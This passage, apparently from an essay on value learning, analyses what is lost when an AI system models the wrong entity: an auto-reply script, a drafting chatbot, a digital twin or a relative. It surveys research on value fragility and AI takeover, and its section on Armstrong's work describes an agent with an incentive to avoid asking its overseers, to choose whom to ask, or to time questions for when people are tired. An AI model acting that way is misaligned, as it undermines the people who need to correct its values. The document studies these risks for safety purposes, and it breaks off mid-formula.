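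The potential harm is large, because whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. Suppose $R$ and $-R$ both fit the behaviour, and $R$ is scaled so that the best possible plan scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Let $v$ be the score of the system's own plan. Compared with the best plan, the system loses $1 - v$ if $R$ is correct and $v$ if $-R$ is correct. These losses add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

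The usual remedy in science is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure the complexity of a pair, $K(p, R)$, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Anyone who has a pair that fits can recover the policy by applying $p$ to $R$, which takes only a short extra instruction. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs above consist of the policy and a few short instructions, so

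$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c$$

for some small $c$, and likewise for the other two. They are among the simplest explanations there are. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward is also a short instruction. If the system ever found the true description of Ana, it would find an almost equally simple one in which she wants the opposite of everything and fails systematically to get it. (This doesn't require anyone to interfere, unlike the danger that a simplicity prior will favour hostile simulators.)

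The result depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible description of Ana is a single character, so the proof assumes a language that expresses the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description of a human is more complex than the three degenerate ones, because it has to state each human bias exactly. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a shopper must include that difference. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

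### What human assumptions do to a script

People routinely infer each other's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, that they didn't get from observation. A value learner could use such assumptions too. A common one is *noisy rationality*, the assumption that people usually choose what they want more, but make more mistakes when they want the options almost equally. Other researchers add particular biases, such as a preference for immediate rewards. These assumptions exclude the indifferent planner and the anti-rational one. If Ana takes the morning train nine times in ten, the system concludes that she likes it, rather than that she hates it and keeps failing to avoid it.

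This is a good reply to the theorem when the system is modelling Ana. The assumptions are about humans, though, and the system will apply them to whatever it has taken for a human. The usual form of noisy rationality is the choice formula that reward models rely on, and it makes the difference in utility between two actions equal to the logarithm of the odds:

$$u(a) - u(b) = \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(b \mid x)}.$$

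Ana's preference for the morning train comes out at $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If the script has answered all 200 messages that arrived during her leave, its perfect record would imply an infinite preference. A cautious system might therefore add one imaginary reply and one imaginary silence, which gives odds of 201 to 1 and a preference of 5.3. By this measure, the script's preference for answering mail is more than twice as strong as Ana's preference for her train. The script replies reliably because it is programmed to, but the formula converts that reliability into strength of desire. Under a scheme like CEV, which gives more weight to strong and clear wishes, the script's preference would outweigh Ana's.

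The system infers the rest of the personality in the same way. The script answers within a second at three in the morning, and sends the same words to Ana's mother as to a spammer. A human who did this would be conscientious, rather cold and sleep-deprived. A system that extrapolated this person's wishes might conclude that they would be happier with fewer messages, or that they needed more rest. These conclusions all come from the system's assumptions. If the script were given a year to reflect, its actual policy would be to answer any mail that arrived during that year.

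Assumptions about human wishes could also make the mistake less serious. If the system expects everyone to share ordinary human wishes, such as not wanting scorpions in the bedroom, it will fill most of the script's utility function with them. The result would resemble an average person with an unusually strong interest in correspondence, and might be a tolerable guide to what Ana wants. But very little of that guidance would come from the record, and the better the assumptions filled the gaps, the less the result would look like a mistake.

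Some non-persons do nothing that resembles choosing. Suppose Ana's mail program downloads the pictures in every newsletter in advance, and the account's log counts each download as an opened message. The log will show that every newsletter was opened within a minute of its arrival, although Ana deletes them unread. A system that relies on the log will model this measuring channel instead of Ana, and infer great enthusiasm for newsletters.

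### AI-written answers from supposed people

Text from an AI model is harder to spot than the output of a script, because the model learned from human writing. Developers who pay people for answers may receive a lot of it. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how much. The researchers offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar to summarize a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. Forty-four workers produced 46 usable summaries. To judge which ones came from a language model, the researchers trained a detector on human summaries from a 2019 version of the same job and on 320 ChatGPT summaries. The detector was right 97% of the time on abstracts it hadn't seen.

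The detector classified 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as synthetic, or 15 (33%) with a stricter threshold. The sample is tiny, and the stricter estimate has a confidence interval of 20 to 45%. The job was also tempting to give to a chatbot, which could quickly do what a person would find tedious. Keystroke records somewhat support the result, since the detector classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

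Later estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In a 2024 sample from the survey company Prolific, 34.3% of participants admitted to using AI on open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, a 2026 paper, describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though people also paste their own words. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth company, about 16% of 400 responses did. Prolific paid for that study and built its detector. The difference between companies may matter more than any average to someone who wants to learn human preferences.

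A survey respondent can also be entirely synthetic. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes online surveys on its own. Each run started with an invented person's age, education, income and home state, and the program kept a record of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the standard questions survey companies use to catch careless people and bots.

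The invented people were also coherent. Those on the lowest incomes paid an average of $591 a month for housing and those on the highest paid $2,154. People over 65 had about three children each but spent no time at children's sports events, since their children had grown up. Knowledge of state capitals rose from 30% among those who hadn't finished high school to 95.5% among those with a postgraduate degree.

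A value learner could fit a sensible utility function to any one of these respondents, but it would describe nobody's wishes. The respondents also shared a trait that Westwood hadn't given them. Whatever their age or politics, they never endorsed two items on a questionnaire about the desire for chaos. Westwood suspects that the model's safety training caused this. If so, a system that learned from thousands of these respondents would find firm, unanimous agreement that came from the company that trained the model.

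Westwood showed that such a program is possible and cheap, but he acknowledges that nobody has precisely measured how often people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the danger and conflates several distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their response. One of the five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, which is a reason to check their argument but doesn't refute it.

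### Simulations of particular people

Some researchers and companies use stand-ins openly. A *digital twin* is a language model that is given a lot of information about one person and answers questions as that person would. If the company had no time to ask Ana what she wanted, it could ask her digital twin instead.

The early results were encouraging. In *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people* (2024), Park and colleagues simulated more than 1,000 individuals using transcripts of two-hour interviews. The simulations reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the simulation matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when retaking the survey. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the simulations match 68%, the relative accuracy is 0.68/0.80, or 85%.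 A second project, Twin-2K-500, simulated over 2,000 people using their answers to more than 500 questions and reported 88%.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) thought these tests were too easy. The data from the interview study aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. Both projects also used well-known questions that may have been in the language models' training data. Peng and colleagues therefore ran 19 new studies, measuring 164 outcomes on subjects from privacy to politics, and invited the people on whom the Twin-2K-500 twins were based. In total, 1,784 people took part, and each person's twin answered the same questions.

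They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between person and twin, as a share of the scale. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which measures whether the twins put people in the right order. To find out how much the personal information helped, they compared the twins with the same language model when it knew less:

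| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Twin with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers made the twins slightly better at ranking people, but hardly better at predicting a given person's answer. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds answer 2 and 4. A model that knows only their backgrounds would answer 3 for both and be off by one each time. Their twins might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still off by one each time.

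The study also measured, in effect, whose policy the twins had. On average, a twin's answers were 0.252 of the scale away from those of its human, 0.175 away from those of the model with no personal information, and 0.132 away from those of the model with demographic facts only. So Ana's twin would answer more like the underlying language model than like Ana. (Part of the larger gap is noise in people's own answers, which no model could predict.)

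The twins also differed from people in consistent directions. Their answers varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more trusting than their humans and more comfortable with algorithms that screen job applicants. On questions with right answers, they showed more knowledge than their humans. They showed the well-known tendency to stick with a default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one the researchers designed, which suggests that the model's training data included accounts of the classic. The twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so such a system would most misrepresent people who already have less influence.

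Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead of the original GPT-4.1 didn't produce better twins overall. The language model may not be the main obstacle, since people are hard to predict from questionnaires. Peng and colleagues gave the same personal information to a conventional statistical model and trained it on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The twins hadn't seen any of those answers, yet they did as well as the statistical model did when trained on about 180.

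All of these studies compare a stand-in's answers with answers that people gave. None measures accuracy after extrapolation, because nobody has a record of what the participants would say after years of learning and thought. A twin could do well in these studies and still fail on extrapolation. Ana's twin might always order the vegetarian meal because most people with her profile do, then stop when somebody offers a good argument about health. Ana would keep ordering it because she objects to killing animals.

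Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of the twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans" that have absorbed some of the language model's values. Apart from those values, the twins resemble Yudkowsky's person who knows more and thinks faster. When a twin gives a better-informed answer than Ana would, the ordinary test counts it as an error, even though it may be the answer Ana would eventually reach. The designers can't use the test to tell which of the twin's departures come from extra knowledge and which come from the model's values.

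A small difference today could also grow. In the earlier toy model of reflection, the same kind of mind reflected from both starting points. But a twin's reflection is a language model's prediction of how a person's thinking would go. Even if the twin started with exactly Ana's opinions, its first round of reflection could lead it to opinions that Ana wouldn't reach through hers.

### Do language models have preferences?

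If a stand-in's answers come mostly from the underlying model, a value learner may end up with the model's preferences, supposing it has any. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that it does. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, in the form of a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that a model picks $x$ when the alternative is $y$ depends on

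$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}},$$

which is the gap between the two means relative to their combined spread. The chance equals the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $z$. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately. Circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) also became rare as the models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained one, which makes these models more consistent than many people by this measure.

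Some of the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's choices were alarming. They implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and that GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. To compare lives across countries, the researchers fitted a curve, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, to the utility of $N$ lives in each country. If two countries have the same $a$, ten lives in one equal one life in the other when their values of $b$ differ by $a \ln 10$, or about $2.3a$. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

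Consistency alone is weak evidence of preference. If a script always picks the alphabetically first option, its choices never form a cycle, and a utility function describes them perfectly. But Mazeika and colleagues also found that the larger models tended to value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results, which the script wouldn't do. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because treating the fitted utilities as the model's wishes requires assuming that the model is a noisy planner and not an indifferent one.

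Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such measurements capture anything stable. They gave five leading models 180 opinion questions for which they had human answers from 15 countries, and changed only the presentation. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Instructing models to answer as someone from a particular country also worked poorly. Even with optimised instructions, the distance between models and humans was almost twice the distance between humans from different countries.

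Khan and colleagues then returned to the value of lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare people from 11 of the countries in the earlier work, once on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side and once on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries. On the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time. (They averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so this isn't an exact repeat of the original measurement.)

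The ranking might be an artefact, because a model that has to break ties may break them the same way each time. Alternatively, the forced choices might reveal a real lean, and "no preference" might be a polite answer that the model learned in training to give whenever it is available. A value learner would have to decide which format counts, and that choice would determine whether it modelled the entity as valuing lives equally. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 study of 24 models, suggests that the problem is general. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

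Other work from 2026 supports both camps. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting problem that set individual risk against the good of the group. The models chose a given option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Most gave the same answer when the researchers relabelled the options. When the surrounding story changed, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed.

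*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tests whether models' answers are only words by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write freely. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, which supports Mazeika and colleagues on consistency. Choosing a task is also closer to behaviour than answering a multiple-choice question. But it is still a disposition to choose, and people can accept that models have this disposition while thinking they have no real wishes.

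Sensitivity to wording doesn't prove that an entity lacks preferences, since people have it too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines human annotators' ratings of how harmful various requests were. The ratings could differ when two prompts made the same request in different words, and the paper concludes that annotators were forming their judgements on the spot. Using consistent answers to identify the humans in a dataset might exclude people and keep AI models instead.

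The more useful finding for stand-ins may come from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026), which collected preferences generated by nine open-weight models for air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's preferences settled quickly and stayed much the same when the prompt was reworded, but they differed widely between models, even on the most likely choice. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable. The two results concern different models and very different choices, and agreement about the state of the world needn't extend to restaurants. At least for everyday choices like Ana's, then, replacing one stand-in with another can change the answer more than rephrasing the question does.

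### Ana's chatbot

The chatbot in Ana's record doesn't pretend to be her, and the company didn't choose it as her stand-in. It drafts replies, and she sends many of them. Suppose colleagues often ask her to join calls on Friday evenings. When she writes the reply herself, she agrees three times in ten. The chatbot's makers trained it to be agreeable, and nine in ten of its drafts say yes. Ana is busy and sends 60% of the drafts without really reading them, and writes the other replies herself. The share of acceptances in the record is

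$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66.$$

Under noisy rationality, Ana's own replies imply that Friday calls have a utility of $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or −0.85, relative to a free evening. The record implies a utility of $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, or +0.66. The assistant therefore wrongly infers that Ana prefers Friday calls to a free evening, and will start to suggest Friday evenings for calls.

Ana did press "send" on the chatbot's drafts, which is some evidence that they reflect her wishes. If she sent only the drafts she agreed with, the record would be an accurate guide to her wishes no matter who had typed it. If she told the chatbot to refuse nicely, she made the decision and the chatbot supplied only the phrasing. But she sends some drafts because changing them is a nuisance, and the record doesn't distinguish those from the ones she meant.

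The error may also shrink with time. Suppose the chatbot is regularly trained to imitate the mail Ana sends. It now accepts in 66% of its drafts, which brings acceptances in the record down to 52%. After another round of training they fall to 43%, and they continue towards 30%, her own rate. This happens because Ana writes some replies herself, and those move the chatbot's rate towards hers. If she sent every draft unread, the rate would stay where the chatbot's makers had set it. The correction also requires Ana's own rate to stay the same. In the clipboard experiment, people defended opinions they had never held because the form in front of them showed those opinions as theirs. Someone whose sent mail shows that she always joins on Fridays might likewise come to believe that she likes to.

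If the chatbot doesn't learn from Ana's mail, the error persists and affects everyone who uses the same product. A developer who pools the records of a million users can expect their individual quirks to average out, but the chatbot's agreeableness won't, because it pushes every record in the same direction, so it would look like a widely shared human wish. If Huang and Diggans's finding carries over to drafting, Ana's apparent wishes could change when the company switches to another chatbot, even though Ana herself hasn't changed.

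Extrapolation would then compound the mistake. To predict what Ana would want after more thought, the assistant needs to explain why she agrees to work on Friday evenings. Drawing on assumptions about humans, it might suppose that she is ambitious, lonely, or fond of her colleagues. Someone who is lonely and fond of her colleagues might well decide, after years of reflection, to build her life around the office, so the assistant could predict this for Ana even though she wants her Friday evenings free.

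## How much is lost when the wrong entity is modelled

An assistant that wrongly concludes that Ana likes Friday calls will cost her some free evenings. A more powerful system could make the same kind of mistake and cost her far more, or nothing at all, because the size of the error in the model doesn't determine the size of the loss. Let $r$ be the intended referent and $r'$ the entity that the system in fact models. Let $b_r$ be the best action by $r$'s preferences, and $b_{r'}$ the best by those of $r'$. If $U_r(b)$ is the expected utility of action $b$ for $r$, the loss is

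$$L = U_r(b_r) - U_r(b_{r'}).$$

The loss can't be negative, because no action beats $b_r$ by $r$'s own preferences, and it is zero whenever the same action is best for both entities.

Suppose the assistant divides a budget of 100 between Ana's food, $x$, and her medicine, $y$, and her utility is $\ln x + \ln y$. The logarithms mean that each extra unit helps her less than the one before. Her best split is 50 and 50. If the system models someone who gives food a weight of 0.6 and medicine 0.4, it will spend 60 and 40, and Ana loses

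$$2\ln 50 - (\ln 60 + \ln 40) = \ln\frac{2500}{2400} \approx 0.04.$$

Utility has no natural unit, so it helps to ask what smaller budget, spent as Ana would like, would leave her equally badly off. In this case it is 98. Other weights give the following results:

| Weight on medicine | Food / medicine | Loss | As bad as a budget of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 60 / 40 | 0.04 | 98 |
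| 0.1 | 90 / 10 | 1.02 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 99 / 1 | 3.23 | 20 |
| 0 | 100 / 0 | unlimited | 0 |

In the last row, the modelled entity doesn't care about medicine at all. The system buys none, and Ana's utility falls to minus infinity.

Now suppose Ana wants to give 100 to charity and her utility is $0.51x + 0.49y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts that two charities receive. She would give everything to the first, for a utility of 51. A referent with the two weights swapped would give everything to the second, which is worth 49 to her. Although the whole donation has moved, she has lost only 2 out of 51, as if her budget had shrunk to 96. The 90/10 split moved only 40 units but caused a loss about ten times as large.

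The one general guarantee is that the loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ if the two utility functions, put on a common scale, never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for any available action. This is because swapping one function for the other can raise the rating of $b_{r'}$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and lower that of $b_r$ by at most $\varepsilon$. But a record of Ana's purchases only shows how she chooses among ordinary options. A strong optimiser may find an option that nobody has ever been offered, and two functions that agree closely on everything in the record can disagree badly about that option.

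### Small errors under strong optimisation

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, uses "value fragility" for the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. He thinks this idea lies behind much of the pessimism about AI, because it suggests that getting a superintelligence's values even slightly wrong would be fatal. The usual illustration is boredom. A mind that had every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. (One reply is that boredom isn't an arbitrary quirk, since any agent that needs to learn has a reason to look for something new.)

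Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this claim for values that an objective leaves out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, so the robot has to trade one attribute against another. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase one that its objective includes.

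The damage may not be visible at first. Suppose Ana starts with 20 units of food and 80 of medicine, and the system cares only about food. Her life improves until the split reaches 50 and 50. At 80 and 20 she is back where she started, and at 99 and 1 she is as badly off as with a budget of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a website's recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1.

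That loss is serious but limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need further assumptions to show that the loss can be unlimited. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one attribute the objective omits must be able to fall very low. The robot must also keep optimising the same objective. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

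One set of conditions sufficient to produce this result includes diminishing returns, so they can't be relied on to keep losses small. In Ana's budget, the curve that makes a 60/40 split almost harmless also makes the last remaining unit of medicine extremely valuable.

The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, where it appeared, liked it but had reservations. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) mentions doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. Its *Review 1* (2020) summarises the theorem as roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. That summary is a fair warning against treating the theorem as a forecast, because whether such a region exists and whether a system could reach it are empirical questions.

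Given the theorem, if an AI models the wrong entity, it matters whether that entity is indifferent to something the intended one needs. A person who gives Ana's medicine a weight of 0.01 still buys some, but a mail script assigns zero weight to the medicine and to nearly everything else she cares about.

### Means that look like ends

A system can also fail badly without leaving anything out, if it partly confuses means with ends. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the effects of this confusion. It distinguishes the *reward* of a situation, which is how good it is in itself, from its *value*, which includes what it is likely to lead to.

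Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. It leads to a middle state with a reward of −1, which leads to a goal with a large reward, after which the process returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A round trip then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the system gives the middle state a reward of 5 because people are pleased to get there. It calculates that a round trip earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 5 per step. So it stays in the middle state, where the true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

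Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of reward with value has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and leaving the common state takes long enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

Some experimental evidence supports the pattern. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that learned a reward function for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, climbed a ladder on the way to a key, and then stayed on the top rung. But some errors of this kind cause no loss. For example, Marklund and colleagues also cite a 1999 method that adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best.

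A system that models the wrong entity could easily mistake means for ends, because much of what surrounds Ana is a means to something else. Her automatic reply exists only to let people know she is away, but a system that takes the script for a person will treat answering mail as a goal. Similarly, a system that models Ana using only her work account might treat meetings as something she wants for their own sake.

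### When strong preferences make predictions unstable

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, looked at a different kind of fragility. They studied preference models that give each option a score and use the difference between two scores to predict which option people will choose. The choice formula that reward models use is one of these. In that formula, the predicted odds for one pair of options follow from the odds for two others:

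$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} \times \frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that people choose option $i$ over option $j$.

Suppose people choose $k$ over $j$ only 2% of the time. If a model has learned that they choose $i$ over $k$ 98.01% of the time, it predicts an even split between $i$ and $j$. If it has learned 99.99%, it predicts that $i$ wins 99.5% of the time. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%.) A difference of about two percentage points on one pair, which could come from randomness in training, changes the other prediction from an even split to near certainty. This happens because 98.01% means odds of about 49 to 1 and 99.99% means odds of 9,999 to 1.

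Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitivity can exceed any limit as preferences approach certainty. They assume that predictions depend only on score differences, change smoothly with them, treat the two options symmetrically, and approach certainty only as the difference grows without limit. The problem is mild away from certainty. Their formula for the size of the sensitive region implies that one prediction changes more than twice as fast as the other for about 7% of possible pairs of probabilities, and more than ten times as fast for about 0.3%.

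The result concerns predicted choices, so it doesn't measure how much utility anyone loses. A wrong prediction about two options that Ana likes equally would lose her no utility. But non-persons are likely to fall in the sensitive region, because software often does the same thing every time. For example, the choice formula gave Ana's script a preference of 5.3 when the designers added one imaginary reply and one imaginary silence to its record. The amount added is an arbitrary technical choice, yet adding a hundredth of each instead raises the preference to 9.9.

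### What changes when the mistake is about who

These results concern errors in an objective and apply whatever caused them. An error about the referent has some further features.

If a system models the wrong entity, all the values it infers may be wrong together. Suppose a system has to learn 100 of Ana's values. It could have an independent 1% chance of getting each value wrong, or a 1% chance of modelling the wrong entity and getting all 100 wrong. The expected number of errors is one in both cases. If losing a single value would ruin the future, the independent errors are much more dangerous, because the chance of at least one error is 63% ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) rather than 1%. If Ana can tolerate a few errors, modelling the wrong entity is the bigger danger, because it gets all her values wrong at once. So people who think value is extremely fragile have less reason to single out this kind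 of error than people who think value is fairly robust.

Errors are also harder to notice when they all come from modelling the wrong person. If a system is right about 99 of Ana's values and wrong about one, the wrong one may stand out because it doesn't fit the rest. If the system has modelled her brother instead, his values will fit each other, and more data from him will only increase the system's confidence.

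The modelled entity may also approve of the result. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) retells the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and points out that the genie could have prevented the disaster by asking whether the king was sure, "even food?" The question works because Midas is the person who would starve. If the genie had mistaken a goldsmith for the king, the goldsmith could have said yes every time it asked. Extrapolating the goldsmith's preferences doesn't help either, since a wiser goldsmith might be even more pleased.

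The third danger is that the system may have a reason to keep modelling the wrong entity. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is good and a 50% chance that causing deaths is good. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present, divided values. If it asks, it expects to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths, with equal probability. Its present values count each cake or death as half a unit, so asking is worth

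$$0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1) + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 3) = 1.$$

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which has an expected value of $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. It therefore prefers not to ask. Designers can fix this by having the agent judge each future by the values it would have in that future. Asking is then worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, so the agent asks.

The fix fails if the agent can predict the answer. If it expects to hear "cake", asking is worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. The same problem arises with Ana and her brother. A system that could do one unit of good for Ana or three for her brother has a reason not to ask who the user is if it expects the company to say Ana. (These figures depend on how the designers put two people's utilities on one scale, and there is no obviously right way to do that.) Armstrong adds that an agent could choose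 whom to ask, or time its questions for when people are tired.

Armstrong works out what would remove the incentive. Let $C(u)$ mean that $u$ is the correct utility function. For every action $a$ and every fact $h$, the agent must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h).$$

The agent may learn which utility function is correct, but its actions may not change what it expects to learn. The condition has to include $h$ because a system could otherwise gain by arranging for its user to turn out to be whichever sibling is easier to serve, while keeping the overall odds between Ana and her brother even.

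Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and he allows that it may be too strict to be useful. He also describes a simpler agent that gets exact compensation whenever its utility function changes, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But it also has no reason to protect the process that updates its values, and it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. Armstrong derives all of this from a model of an ideal agent and reports no experiments.

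### Why the loss might be mild

In a reply in the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano argued that designers should use imperfect descriptions, whether in words or through a definition of a human mind, to give an indirect instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want". They should do this instead of trying to describe values, and should add advice such as asking people when the time comes. He called these targets "much less fragile" and concluded that the fragility of value has little bearing on whether the approach is feasible.

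There is a good reason to agree with him about small errors. Someone listing Ana's values may forget boredom, and a strong optimiser will exploit the omission. If they instead try to point the AI at Ana and it models her brother, it is still modelling a complete human being, who dislikes repetition and can object if things go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions for a disaster include an omitted value, and a real person is missing far fewer values than a list is.

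But the argument assumes that the pointer picks out a person. If "people" refers to whatever produces text in Ana's account, "ask people" may mean asking the chatbot. A description can be slightly wrong, but a wrong pointer may pick out her brother or a script, with no intermediate case. Indirection seems to make small losses more likely, though a smaller chance of very large losses remains.

Shared human needs also support the mild view, since nearly everyone wants food, health and company. This agreement exists before any reflection, though people dispute whether reflection would make their remaining differences converge.

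People often want the same things, but each wants them for themselves. Ana and her brother both want medicine when they are ill, and a system that serves only him will buy his. Treating Ana is a separate expense, and he may give it very little weight. Shared needs protect Ana when the decision affects everyone alike, as with clean air, or when the modelled person cares about others.

Diminishing returns help in two ways. First, near the best split of Ana's budget, the loss grows with the square of the error, so an error of 10 units produces a loss of 0.04 and an error of 5 produces a loss of 0.01. Second, they help when a system controls great wealth. Suppose her brother's utility is logarithmic and gives Ana's welfare a weight of only 0.01. Out of a budget of a million, she would receive 10,000, a hundred times what she has now. She would be much better off than today, but her loss would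 still be large because the formula compares her outcome with the best the system could have done for her. People may disagree about how bad a wrong referent would be partly because they use different comparisons.

### From a near miss to an opponent

A simple model gives a rough scale for comparing wrong referents. Suppose a system can push the world a fixed distance in any direction, and each entity has one direction that it likes best. If the angle between Ana's direction and the modelled entity's is $\theta$, and a push in her own direction is worth 1 to her, then

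$$L = 1 - \cos\theta.$$

When the angle between the two sets of preferences is 20 degrees, the loss is 0.06. At 90 degrees, where the preferences are unrelated, the loss is 1, and at 180 degrees, where they are exactly opposed, it is 2.

In the model, an unrelated goal is no worse than doing nothing, because a push at a right angle leaves Ana where she was. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a reason to expect worse. A robot with random, untrained behaviour will probably fall over. A superintelligent robot maximising a random reward function will do everything it can to rearrange the world, and most rearrangements would destroy things that people need. Optimising the opposite of what people want would typically be far worse. These comparisons are informal, and the paper's theorems assume a large gap between doing nothing useful and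 pursuing an unrelated goal.

From that starting point, the paper derives how much information about a person's preferences an objective must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. The minimum number of bits is

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right],$$

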